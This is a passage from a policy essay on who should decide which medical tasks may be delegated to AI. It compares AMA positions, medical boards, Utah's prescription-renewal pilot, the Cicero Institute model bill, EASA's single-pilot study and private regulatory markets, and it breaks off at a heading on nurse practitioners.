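Delegates disagreed about how far to go. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, wanted more study rather than a resolution. She also objected to Utah's pilot, saying that some refills, including those for controlled substances, are more than paperwork, although Utah's contract forbids the software to renew controlled substances. Leanna Knight, a delegate for doctors in training, feared that poor communities would get "algorithmic care" while others saw doctors. She also said that AI might one day be more efficient than doctors, but that this would not justify giving up "the humanity of being someone's doctor", an objection that no safety trial could resolve.

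The AMA wants a doctor involved when AI is used to treat patients. It applied the same principle to insurers, opposing the use of AI in place of a doctor's review when they decide whether to pay for care.

In August, the AMA took a softer line on individual tasks. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) says the aim is "not to preserve every task physicians perform today". The AMA wants doctors to help define which responsibilities stay with them and which can go to technology, other staff or patients. The Digital Medicine Society (2026), which worked on this framework with the AMA, held a meeting in May to set out doctors' "non-delegable responsibilities". The published framework names five enduring responsibilities, such as clinical judgement and preserving trust. It lists no tasks that AI must not do, so it would be little help to a state official deciding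 whether software may renew a prescription for a blood-pressure drug.

The October framework is more concrete and concerns AI agents, which can carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that an agent must be supported by evidence and perform well consistently before it takes on clinical functions. The framework includes questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, adds that these questions also guide licensing. Any licence would cover a defined function and would not allow the system to practise medicine.

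This is the AMA's best answer to the charge that it simply wants to keep machines out, because it gives developers something to aim for. But it is hard to reconcile with the June resolution. If a doctor must always direct a system's use, even good evidence can give the system little authority over a task. Much also depends on how much evidence the AMA would ask for and who would judge it.

Later in October, the AMA published a liability framework. Muoio (2026) reports in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that it sets out how different parties should share responsibility for decisions and failures involving clinical AI. The AMA's existing policy, as Tyroch reprints it, places liability on whoever is best able to know and reduce the risks. Under this policy, developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for failures and misdiagnoses and carry insurance. Doctors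 should not be liable for a tool's performance if they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety.

In November, the AMA adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician, which it described as "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine. The policy is compatible with October's narrower licence for a defined function. It would block proposals to treat software as an independent medical provider, but it would have little effect in Utah, where Doctronic's software operates under a waiver instead of a licence.

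### Boards and associations have different jobs

A professional association answers to its members and can lobby for whatever they want. A licensing board has a legal duty to protect the public, but it can discipline only people who hold, or should hold, its licence. This difference explains much of their disagreement about AI.

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which does not issue licenses, said in its 2024 guidance that doctors are responsible for how they respond to an AI tool's recommendations. In May 2026, the FSMB set up a workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards, with particular emphasis on AI that performs clinical functions with little or no direct supervision by a doctor. *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) says the group will study regulatory sandboxes, services sold directly to patients and the standards of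 care that should apply to AI tools. The announcement does not rule out autonomous AI. It came more than four months after Utah announced its pilot and gave no date for the workgroup's report.

Some doctors objected to the federation keeping that question open. Roxanne Tyroch, a member of the AMA's private practice section, proposed model legislation to stop the federation from "enabling" independent licences for AI "providers". The June resolution instead asked the AMA to study how states might regulate and license autonomous systems.

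Psychology boards differ mainly in how much they leave to the individual psychologist. Quebec does not prohibit AI in professional practice and relies on psychologists' judgement. Arizona's board has not endorsed AI for diagnosis, risk assessment or administering psychological tests. Minnesota's board was discussing AI at every meeting but had not proposed any legislation on generative AI. A profession that sets its own limits may therefore set different ones in different places.

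The boards' position that responsibility stays with the psychologist can coexist with the AMA's wish to shift liability to developers, because discipline and compensation serve different purposes. If a psychologist copies a false diagnosis from a program without checking it, a board can suspend the psychologist while a court orders the developer to pay the client. The American Bar Association's guidance likewise leaves lawyers responsible for work they produce with AI. The case is harder when a doctor checks carefully and still misses a hidden flaw. The AMA would protect that doctor from liability, and a board that asked only whether the doctor had used sound judgement might not impose discipline either, which would leave only the developer to answer for the mistake.

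### Doctors know medicine, not software

Critics object that a doctor may understand prescribing without understanding the AI system that prescribes, and Haupt would not let such a doctor supervise it. Regulators also admit they are still learning about AI. Diana Medina, who chairs Arizona's psychology board, told ASPPB that regulators, like the profession, are "learning rapidly while attempting to keep pace with technological change". Sarah Ledgerwood, a lawyer for Missouri's licensing division, said she had used AI only "in a very limited way".

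Many decisions about delegation can be made without knowing about software. The board members who criticised Utah's drug list needed to know what flecainide does to the heart, not how the model worked. Professional bodies can also bring in technical experts, as the federation plans to do in its workgroup. The AMA wants developers to tell doctors what data they used to train a system, how they tested it and where it is likely to fail.

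The objection is stronger when someone has to decide whether a particular system is good enough. If a system makes one serious mistake in every thousand renewals, a doctor who reviews 500 a year will meet one about once every two years, and will probably take it for an isolated slip. Only someone who collects results from many doctors could see the pattern, and a software update might change it overnight. Even the AMA, the leading advocate of physician control, seems to recognise that doctors should not certify the software on their own. It wants the AI that insurers use to review claims to be audited every year and after any significant change to the model, and it has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI by the FDA.

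### Most AI developers belong to no profession

The other objection is that professional discipline does not apply to the engineers who build AI, since they hold no licence. Doctors have some indirect influence over developers, because they can refuse to buy a system whose maker will not disclose how it works. They lose that influence when patients consult a chatbot instead of a doctor.

Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor, would close this gap by making AI engineering a profession. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she proposes requiring engineers to have a licence to build commercial AI products. Engineers would write technical standards for each field of use and discipline colleagues who broke them. Sharma argues that many failures begin with engineers who do not know how to build safer systems or whose employers tell them not to. A licence would deal with the first problem through training.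 It could ease the second by giving engineers a professional duty as grounds for refusing an employer's orders, much as a hospital doctor can refuse to give treatment that would harm the patient. She expects less from government, which she thinks lacks the expertise and agility to police engineering practice and may give in to the industry.

The main weakness of the proposal is that a licence depends on settled knowledge, which AI engineers do not yet have. A medical exam can test whether candidates know which drugs are dangerous together, but no exam could test for a method that reliably prevents a language model from producing made-up facts, because nobody has one. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, opposed licences for software engineers in 1999, partly because it thought them premature. The national council that writes American engineering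 exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Most software engineers could work without a licence, so the exam would attract far more candidates if the licence were compulsory, but the council would still have to decide what to test.

Discipline would also be difficult, because a board of AI engineers would often struggle to decide whose licence to take away. A doctor usually makes decisions about a patient personally, but hundreds of engineers may work on one model. A harmful answer may come from training data that one team chose, a method that another designed and a release date that an executive set.

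## The case for giving the decision to outside regulators

Two groups want outside regulators, rather than the professions, to decide what to delegate to AI, but they want opposite things from those regulators. One group thinks doctors and lawyers block useful delegation, and hopes an outside body would allow it sooner. The other thinks professions are too lenient with their own members, and wants AI to pass independent safety tests before anyone relies on it, as drugs and aircraft must. Both groups would overrule Utah's medical board. The first would do so to speed up the prescription pilot, and the second perhaps to replace the pilot with a stricter trial.

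### Friedman's attack on medical licensing

The economist Milton Friedman made the first group's case in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). States licensed only graduates of approved medical schools, and the AMA had a large part in approving the schools, so it could limit the number of doctors by limiting the number of students. Friedman wrote that the United States admitted no more foreign-trained doctors to practice in the five years after 1933 than in the five years before, even though doctors were fleeing Germany.

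Friedman also argued that licensing can worsen the care people get even while it improves the doctors. He recalled a meeting at which a colleague asked lawyers whether the law should ban every car below the standard of a Cadillac. One replied that the country could not afford anything but Cadillac lawyers. Friedman argued that such a ban would leave many people without a car. Strict entry rules make doctors scarce and expensive, so some patients see no doctor at all, and doctors spend part of their day on work that people with less training could do.

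This is the first group's best argument, and it applies to software as well as people. Even if a program were slightly worse than a doctor at renewing prescriptions, it would still help a patient who cannot get an appointment.

Friedman, though, wanted to abolish the compulsory licence rather than improve the regulator, and to rely on malpractice suits and the reputations of large medical firms. That remedy works poorly if patients cannot tell good care from bad, as Arrow argued a year later. Friedman's colleague George Stigler later argued that industries tend to win control of their regulators, which is as much a worry for a new AI agency as for a medical board.

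### What the Cicero Institute proposes

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, would keep licensing but take the licensing of AI away from the professions. In January it published the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) for state legislatures to copy. It issued version 2.0 on 17 August under a new title, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). ALEC has posted that text as a draft, which becomes ALEC policy only if its members and board approve it. Version 2.1 followed on 25 September and, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), has the same provisional licence, time limit, voting rule and cap on damages.

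The institute argues that shortages and long waits are harming patients now, so delay also does harm. Its summary memo, also called *The AI Clinical Services Act*, adds that people already use unsupervised health apps. On this view, a legislature can only choose whether AI treats patients inside the health system, with insurance and monitoring, or outside it.

The bill licenses a company as an "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". The company owes its patients the same duties a human provider would, and they can sue it for malpractice. It must appoint a doctor as medical director to oversee safety, but the director is not automatically liable for what the software does.

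Version 2.0 sorts services by how much the AI does alone and how dangerous the patient's condition is:

| Level | What the AI does | Does the company need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Gives information, or advice on conditions that are not urgent | No, but it may apply for one, for instance to bill for the service |
| L1 | Advises on critical or urgent conditions | Yes, if people would rely on the advice in place of independent clinical judgement |
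| L2 | Acts by itself while a clinician can intervene | Yes, except for preventive services that order no drugs, tests or devices |
| L3 | Acts without a clinician in each case | Yes |

At L2 and L3, the software may prescribe any drug within its approved scope except controlled substances. The last phase of Doctronic's pilot, in which most renewals are issued without being reviewed first, would be L3.

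The table shows a gap in the institute's argument about unsupervised apps. A chatbot that suggests diagnoses directly to patients needs no licence unless the condition is critical or urgent, so much of the consumer use the institute wants regulated would remain outside regulation.

A new company normally spends at least two years in a sandbox under a provisional licence, though it can apply to leave early. The director of the state's licensing division may limit where the company operates, how many patients it takes and which conditions it treats, and may require doctors to review a set number of cases. To earn a full licence, the company must perform at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider.

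Two exceptions weaken these controls. First, the limits on location and patient numbers do not apply to consenting patients whom a doctor certifies as high-need, including people with several chronic illnesses and people who cannot see a suitable clinician in time. These patients may gain the most from the service but could also be harmed the most by a mistake. Second, companies must keep a copy of each version of their software for two years so that the state can replay a decision, but they need not keep code they cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model. If that model made the decision, an auditor could not replay that step.

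The director has 30 days to check that an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the ethics review needs longer. If the director misses the deadline, the company can get a provisional licence by swearing, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the minimum requirements. The licence lasts for 90 days or until the director decides, whichever comes first. The deadline stops an office from blocking an application by ignoring it, but it also allows an unexamined system to treat patients for up to 90 days.

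The governor appoints the board's nine members and can remove them at will. Four are licensed health workers, one represents the public, and four are experts in fields such as AI, health technology, ethics or patient safety. The board is mostly advisory, but the director needs six of its nine votes to adopt any general rule or benchmark that materially restricts AI providers or makes it harder to enter the market. Rules that loosen restrictions don't need this vote. To adopt a restrictive rule, the director must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

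If all four health workers and the public member wanted a restriction, they would still be one vote short, so the four experts could block it. The membership clause does not exclude employees of AI companies. The bill also bars other licensing boards from restricting the lawful use of a licensed AI service. A medical board could still discipline doctors for their own misconduct, but it could not tell them to avoid the service.

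The bill caps what patients can recover for pain and other non-financial losses while a company is in the sandbox and substantially complies with the law. Each state sets the amount. Medical bills and lost earnings stay uncapped, and the cap does not protect a company that was grossly negligent. If the software wrongly renews a drug and a retired patient suffers permanent kidney damage, she can recover her medical costs, but she has no wages to lose, so the cap may cut most of the rest of her claim. A younger patient with a salary would lose a smaller share of her claim.

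The bill also requires companies to carry malpractice insurance, report serious harm, put the patient's interests first and keep advertising out of consultations.

### Idaho, Iowa and the burden of proof

Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed. FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026) shows that the Idaho bill went to the House business committee on 25 March, the day it was introduced, and records no vote. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which scores bills by whether they enlarge government, objected from the right. It gave this one minus six, noting that the bill would create an 11-member board and a new licensing programme.

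The model has since moved further from control by a board. Idaho's board would have made and enforced rules, whereas the August version leaves those powers with the director. Version 2.0 also defines advisory software more loosely than the Iowa Legislature's text, because it does not require the user to review the software's suggestions "for each patient encounter".

The main objection to the bill comes from Azra Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic. She argues that the two-thirds rule and the bar on other boards shift the burden of proof onto the regulator. She also points out that the bill warns against protecting the economic interests of health professions, while its damages cap, voting rule and insurance provisions serve those of AI companies. The Cicero Institute's own pitch, *Unleashing Clinical AI*, supports her argument because it offers "legal certainty for investors" and a way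 for start-ups to avoid waiting years for federal device clearance.

The institute can correctly answer that a company must still prove itself before it gets a full licence, and that the director can suspend a dangerous service without asking the board. But the company proves itself against benchmarks, and the director may need six votes to make a benchmark stricter. There is also no agreed standard. Tanner (2026) reports in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 per cent accuracy would be good enough for software that detects sepsis, and said "We don't know". Without an agreed threshold, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose, and here that side is the state, which depends on the companies for much of its data.

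The damages cap is harder to defend than the time limit. Nolla Health entered Utah's sandbox under a contract that forbids it to limit its liability for harm, so at least one company did not need a cap to take part. In November, Utah's AI office drafted its own bill on clinical AI for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft that would hold the company responsible as a provider and would not protect it from malpractice claims.

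### Testing a product before anyone relies on it

Supporters of outside regulation often complain that professions are lenient with their own members. Congress acted on a similar complaint in 2002, after the Enron scandal, when it took oversight of public-company auditors away from the accounting profession. But the best argument for testing AI independently would hold even if every professional board were strict. A board can step in after the first complaints about a careless doctor, who harms only their own patients, but a fault in widely used software may harm thousands of people in the same way before anyone notices a pattern. Such software is therefore worth testing before it is used.

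Product regulators usually leave the testing to the manufacturer but decide what counts as proof. The manufacturer states what the product is for and who will use it, then agrees with the regulator on what it must show, ideally before any results are in. For a drug, small trials normally test safety and dose first, and larger trials then compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The regulator's scientists examine the data and can inspect the trial sites or demand more evidence. Approval covers only the stated use. Afterwards, the manufacturer must report harms and may need new approval for a significant change.

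Utah's contract with Doctronic set no pass mark for the software that renews prescriptions. A regulator of this kind would have set one, and would also have wanted independent reviewers and test cases in which the danger appears only in the full medical record. The FDA cannot simply take on this role, because it does not regulate the practice of medicine. According to Penn LDI, a team led by Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the health department.

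### One pilot at the controls

European aviation provides an example of an outside regulator judging delegation on evidence. European rules require two pilots on passenger jets. Aircraft manufacturers approached the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) about letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, with automation compensating for the absent pilot. Long flights could then carry fewer pilots. EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres to study whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at work.

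In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) went through the events a crew may face, from a fuel leak to a hijacking, and worked out what would change with one pilot asleep. They drew on earlier research, industry interviews, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment on sleep, which used an Airbus A320 simulator. The researchers wanted ten crews to come twice each, but they struggled to recruit pilots and tested five crews once. The pilots arrived at three in the morning, and at half past six the first officer went to sleep in the cockpit. For three of the crews, the destination airport closed 67 minutes later, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and three minutes after that an engine caught fire. The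 other two crews had the same fire about 40 minutes after a full rest period had ended. The crews with a newly woken first officer dealt with the fire just as fast. But one first officer did not feel fit to act, and his captain had to do the work of both.

The second experiment, which Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025) report in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, tested decisions. In September 2024, crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in which the lone pilot faced either a passenger whose illness grew worse or a double hydraulic failure. This time the resting pilot stayed awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar, came back when called, and was supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes to imitate someone waking up. Most participants found that rule hard to follow. One lone pilot chose the wrong airport for an emergency landing, and the crew corrected the mistake only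 after the colleague returned.

The final report found several jobs that a second pilot does and that no available system does as well:

- A colleague notices when a pilot falls ill. In an older simulator study, that took 90 seconds on average even when the signs were subtle. Rutten and colleagues found no instrument that could match a human at this, and cabin crew who looked in every 15 minutes would often be too late.
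- A colleague catches slips. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for the rest.
- A colleague is awake. Grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

Toilet breaks were also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them, and a pilot was to be alone for up to two and a half hours.

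EASA concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that, in today's cockpits, one pilot in the cruise was as safe as two. It redirected its rulemaking towards new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. It might reconsider the size of the crew only if data from those flights show a safety benefit. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expected that advanced automation projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly might stay at the research stage for years.

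The manufacturers argued that cockpits are already highly automated and that future ones would also monitor the pilot's condition. They could fairly object that the experiments used today's cockpits instead of the planned ones. But they had not given the researchers details of the planned systems, so the researchers could not assess them. A regulator that allowed the change anyway would have been relying on the manufacturers' unverified claims.

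Pilots' unions opposed the plan from the start. The European Cockpit Association argued in a position paper that putting economic gains first has tended to harm flight safety. When EASA paused its work, the unions welcomed the delay out of concern for both safety and jobs, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, so their motives were as mixed as those of doctors who oppose AI prescribing. Some of the evidence also came from pilots, including ratings of their own fatigue and boredom, which their interest in the outcome might have influenced. But the evidence about the wrong airport and the missing monitoring equipment does not depend on anyone's opinion. EASA could use pilots' knowledge without letting them make the decision.

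The experiments were too small to settle how safe the plan was. At a meeting minuted by EASA, a researcher said that about ten crews per task could not give statistically relevant results. The outcome therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. EASA expected proof that one pilot would be as safe as two and did not get it. Under the Cicero Institute's bill, officials presume that a service is allowed unless they can identify a specific risk backed by data. To block the plan under that rule, an official would have had to explain why crews with a newly woken pilot put out the fire as fast as the others.

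EASA's caution also did little harm. Passengers can still fly if the law requires two pilots, and the researchers expected no economic gain from the plan unless Europe also relaxed its limits on flying hours. In medicine, the same caution does little harm to patients who already have a doctor to renew a prescription, but those without one may have to go without the drug while regulators wait for proof.

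## The case for dividing the decision

EASA drew on pilots' knowledge but kept the decision for itself. Some reformers would divide decisions about delegation more evenly, because professions and regulators each lack something the other has. Doctors know which prescriptions are risky to renew, but they earn money from renewing them. An outside agency can test software on thousands of cases, but it may not know which cases to include, and it may come to favor the companies it regulates.

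The table applies four designs to one question, whether software may renew prescriptions without a doctor. The last two rows describe proposals.

| Design | Who proposes | Who decides | Who can block or overturn | Who pays | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional regulator under an oversight body | The regulator | Its appointed board or council | The oversight body can criticise a rule but may have no veto | Practitioners or the government | A disciplined doctor; in the UK, also the oversight body |
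| Board with a lay majority or a state supervisor | The board | The board, by vote | The lay members if they vote together, or the supervisor | Practitioners, through licence fees | Usually the disciplined doctor |
| Professional standard, outside test | The software company | The profession sets the pass mark and the tester applies it | Either one, in effect | Probably the company | The company, if the law allows it |
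| Competing private regulators | A private regulator, in the rules it offers | The government sets the target, the private regulator the method | The government, by suspending the private regulator's licence | The company | The company can switch regulators |

### Regulators with an overseer

The General Medical Council (GMC) licenses Britain's doctors and sets their standards. Doctors used to elect most of the council's members. The government ended the elections after several scandals over doctors whom the council had failed to stop. The Privy Council, a formal body of senior politicians, now appoints equal numbers of doctors and lay people through open competition. A separate tribunal decides serious disciplinary cases, usually with a lawyer, a lay person and a doctor on the panel.

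The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) is an independent body, accountable to Parliament, that oversees ten regulators, according to its *Section 29 Process and Guidelines* (2025). It reviews how well they perform. It can also take a disciplinary decision to court if it thinks the decision fails to protect the public, according to HCPTS's *Professional Standards Authority (PSA)*, a guide from a British tribunal service. American courts can strike down a board's penalty but can't increase it, so patients there have nobody to challenge a penalty that is too light. The PSA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021/22* lists 15 completed appeals for that year, all of which the PSA won or settled.

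The regulators pay for their own overseer. The UK Government's *Consultation Response* explains that a 2010 review found no compelling reason for taxpayers to keep funding the overseer and recommended a compulsory levy. The Privy Council makes the rules for the levy, so a regulator that dislikes an audit can't retaliate by withholding money.

These powers would help only a little with AI. The Professional Standards Authority (PSA) can challenge how a panel treats one doctor, but a decision to let doctors rely on renewal software would be a rule or guidance, and it would affect every patient at once. The PSA has warned that regulators with more freedom over their rules might adopt processes that suit themselves and protect the public less well. In 2014 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in the UK, recommended giving the PSA a role in overseeing rule-making.

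British Columbia has gone further with its Health Professions and Occupations Act, which took effect on 1 April 2026. Blakes' *New Health Professions and Occupations Act in British Columbia* (2026) traces the Act to a 2019 report by Harry Cayton, a former head of the PSA. A superintendent now oversees the province's six health regulators, known as colleges. The provincial government funds the superintendent's office, which audits the colleges, recommends board members on merit and assesses whether more occupations need regulation (Government of British Columbia, 2026). The office also houses an independent tribunal for serious misconduct, while the colleges still investigate complaints. The Ministry of Health appoints the board members, according to Doctors of BC (2026), the province's medical association. The ministry also planned to start a broad review of professions' scopes of practice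 in late spring.

CFJC Today's *B.C. launching new health-care regulatory regime, amid concern from doctors group* (2026) reports a warning from Doctors of BC that the new system could politicise jobs meant to protect patients. The association is hardly neutral, since doctors have lost the power to elect members of their college's board. But its concern is reasonable where AI is involved, because a government that hopes software will shorten waiting lists could appoint people who agree. The government also runs the review of who may perform which tasks.

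Adding an overseer can also blur responsibility. For example, a college might let doctors rely on renewal software that then misses a patient's kidney failure. The ministry would have reviewed the scope of practice, the college would have written the standard, the superintendent would have audited the college, and the tribunal would judge the doctor. Each could reasonably blame another, and none of them licenses the company that wrote the software.

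Reform also takes time away from other work. *Regulating in a Digital Age* (2026) surveyed 119 people in Canadian professional regulation in early 2024 and interviewed 12. More than half of those surveyed reported revising practice standards since 2020 because of technology, but few regulators had a systematic approach to it. Many of British Columbia's health regulators were busy at the time preparing for mergers and the new Act.

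### Lay majorities and state supervisors

A simpler reform changes who votes on the board. According to *Public Members*, an account from the early 2000s, the Federation of State Medical Boards suggested giving the public a quarter of the seats, while Public Citizen wanted at least half. By 2021 the public held at least a quarter of the votes on nearly half of state medical boards, according to a study by Doug Wojcieszak summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Consumer background and composition on state medical boards* (2021). In California, State Senator Richard Roth proposed two extra public seats, which would give the public a majority on a 17-member medical board. Roth told Clark of MedPage Today that this would make the board more open about how it enforces its rules and makes decisions.

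The alternative keeps practitioners in control of the board but lets a state official outside the profession overturn its decisions, the kind of active supervision the Supreme Court asked for in 2015. If a medical board banned renewal software, the official would ask whether the ban protected patients or only doctors' incomes, and could cancel the ban.

Lay members may defer to the doctors they serve with. More than half of the public members in Wojcieszak's study had no measurable medical experience. A retired teacher who hears eight doctors call a drug too dangerous for software to handle has little basis for disagreeing. Lay members with a medical background could argue back, but many would have worked in health care and might share the field's outlook.

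Law and Hansen (2010), in *Medical Licensing Board Characteristics and Physician Discipline*, tested whether lay members make boards stricter. Using data on 65 American medical boards from four years between 1993 and 2003, they compared each board with itself as its membership and powers changed. A higher share of lay members made no statistically significant difference to how often a board disciplined doctors. An earlier study by Dolan and Urban, using data from 1960 to 1977, found that boards with more lay members disciplined doctors more often.

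Law and Hansen's result provides little evidence about lay majorities, because no board in their data had one. On most boards, outsiders held between 10 and 30 per cent of the seats. Such a minority could still have had some influence if, as Law and Hansen understood, boards usually needed near-unanimity to act.

Independence from the state government made a clearer difference. Boards that could discipline doctors without consulting another department took 1.66 more disciplinary actions a year per 1,000 doctors, equal to 23.5 per cent of the average. Boards with more staff also took more action. The finding on independence counts against state supervision, though an official who checks only for protectionism might not slow discipline as much.

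Both studies counted penalties, which are weak evidence of whether lay members change a board's view of who or what may do a profession's work. The split over signing the Utah board's letter is also ambiguous, because the later vote to ratify it was unanimous.

### A professional standard and an outside test

Doctors could write the standard, and an outside body could check the software against it. Penn LDI's proposal, in which a federal office certifies a system and states decide its scope, already separates part of the work this way. In a fuller version, doctors and pharmacists would list the questions the software must ask about each drug and the laboratory results it needs, and would set the number of serious mistakes acceptable in 10,000 renewals. The outside body would then test the software on cases the company had never seen.

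Some of the legal groundwork for dividing the decision exists. LaRocco and colleagues report that FDA guidance from January 2026 places autonomous clinical software under the agency's regulation. They also note that H.R. 238, the bill in Congress on AI prescribers, would give both states and the FDA a role in authorising them.

Requiring two approvals takes longer and can keep good software out. Suppose the profession and the tester must each approve every system, and each wrongly rejects 20 per cent of safe systems and wrongly approves 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Either body alone would approve 80 of every 100 safe systems and 20 of every 100 unsafe ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, requiring both approvals lets through 64 of the safe systems (0.8 × 0.8) and 4 of the unsafe ones (0.2 × 0.2). If both bodies rely on the company's own data, though, they will tend to make the same mistakes,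 and the second approval will add delay but little protection.

A profession could avoid most of the delay by setting a standard once for each task and leaving the tester to check individual systems and updates against it. The profession could still block every system by demanding an accuracy that no doctor achieves. Requiring software only to match a competent doctor would prevent this, but someone would have to measure how often competent doctors make mistakes.

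### Credentials for AI-assisted work

A medical licence certifies a person, but the safety of AI-assisted work also depends on the software and on how the person uses it. Lovén suggests narrower credentials that certify a particular way of working with AI. Pilots of large aircraft already need a similar credential, a type rating for the model they fly, as well as a pilot's licence. A pharmacist might qualify to renew prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs with one tested program, without gaining any wider power to prescribe.

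Lovén also proposes a credential that makes its holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, so they must pay for harm even if they checked it carefully. Patients would know whom to sue. But a doctor can't find every hidden flaw in a program, and the AMA wants developers to pay for such flaws. Few doctors would sign without insurance, so insurers might decide which programs doctors use.

A third proposal is to audit the whole workflow, which could reveal problems that testing the software alone would miss. A renewal program might be safe in a clinic that gives it the full medical record but dangerous in one where it relies on the patient's memory. Lovén points to investment research, where European financial rules already lead firms to audit how their analysts work.

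These ideas are still preliminary, and Lovén concedes that nobody has systematically adapted the precedents to medicine, law or accountancy. Software also changes much faster than aircraft, so a credential tied to one version might be out of date within weeks unless someone decides which updates are large enough to need a new test.

### Private regulators that compete

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then also affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubt that governments can attract the engineers they need to regulate AI. They also object to leaving the details to industry standards bodies, which do not answer to voters. They propose that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) set out an earlier version of the idea.

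The government sets a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods will meet it. Each company then chooses one, pays it and may later switch. The private regulator writes rules, monitors the company and can impose fines. It may also build software to watch the company's systems. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the private regulator's licence. Private regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency, because the government has fixed how safe the results must be.

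A state might allow one serious mistake in every 10,000 prescription renewals. One private regulator might check a sample of renewals every day, while another might require a doctor to review renewals of the riskiest drugs. Either regulator could hire doctors to help write its rules, but the medical profession would have no veto.

A company that chooses and pays its own regulator has a strong incentive to pick a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger and cite two failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had legal protection from liability for their errors and no formal government oversight. The Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee the Boeing 737 MAX properly before its fatal crashes. Hadfield and Clark hope that private regulators would expose rivals who cheat, and argue that a government can watch five or ten regulators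 more easily than a thousand companies. But a private regulator losing customers to a lenient rival could also become lenient itself.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to study how government payments might prevent this. In their model, each private regulator decides whether to invest in good testing. Companies see its choice, then decide whether to cut corners. The example below assumes that good testing costs the regulator 1 per company. Companies behave safely under a careful regulator and cut corners under a careless one, which never catches them.

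| Invented example: what the government pays per company | Careful regulator earns | Careless regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in every case | 2 | 3 |
| 3 only if the regulator catches the company cutting corners | −1 | 0 |
| 3 unless the regulator missed something it should have caught | 2 | 0 |

A flat payment rewards carelessness. Paying regulators for the companies they catch also fails, because a careful regulator deters companies from cutting corners and then has nobody to catch. Only the last rule, which Bova and colleagues recommend, makes careful testing the better choice for the regulator. It works only if the government finds out what the regulator missed. That requires the government to have its own experts, and the lack of them was a main reason for turning to private regulators. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must keep watching the market closely, but in their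 model private regulators still balance safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation does.

California adopted a much weaker version in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate private "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI systems. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending a designation. A company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. But no company has to use a verifier, and the law sets no safety target for verifiers to enforce. A companion law creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to CIO Dive.

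Earlier drafts gave companies a stronger reason to take part. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes one that granted immunity from civil suits over harm caused by certified AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) includes another, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That is better for injured patients but gives companies less reason to volunteer. Amendments on 24 August also removed a planned state AI commission. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the amendments but still called the scheme premature.

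SB 813 also leaves open which professional tasks AI may do. If a company's renewal software passed an audit, the company would still need authority under licensing law before the software could prescribe by itself in California.

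## What happened when doctors' and dentists' tasks went to other workers

Long before AI, nurses, pharmacists and dental therapists asked to do work that the law reserved for doctors and dentists. Doctors and dentists usually predicted that patients would suffer. Where legislators allowed the change anyway, researchers could compare the prediction with what happened. Their studies are the main historical test of whether professions reserve too much work for themselves.

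The AMA still makes the same prediction. Henry reports in *How the AMA is fighting—and winning—for physicians at the state level* that in 2024 the association helped defeat more than 80 state bills that would have widened other health workers' scope of practice. The AMA calls such bills "scope creep" and a threat to patient safety. The bills covered nurse practitioners, nurse anaesthetists, pharmacists, psychologists, optometrists and naturopaths, whose training and tasks have little in common. If an association gives the same warning about every rival, the warning does little to help legislators judge any one of them, so they have to look at outcomes instead.

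### Nurse practitioners in ordinary clinics

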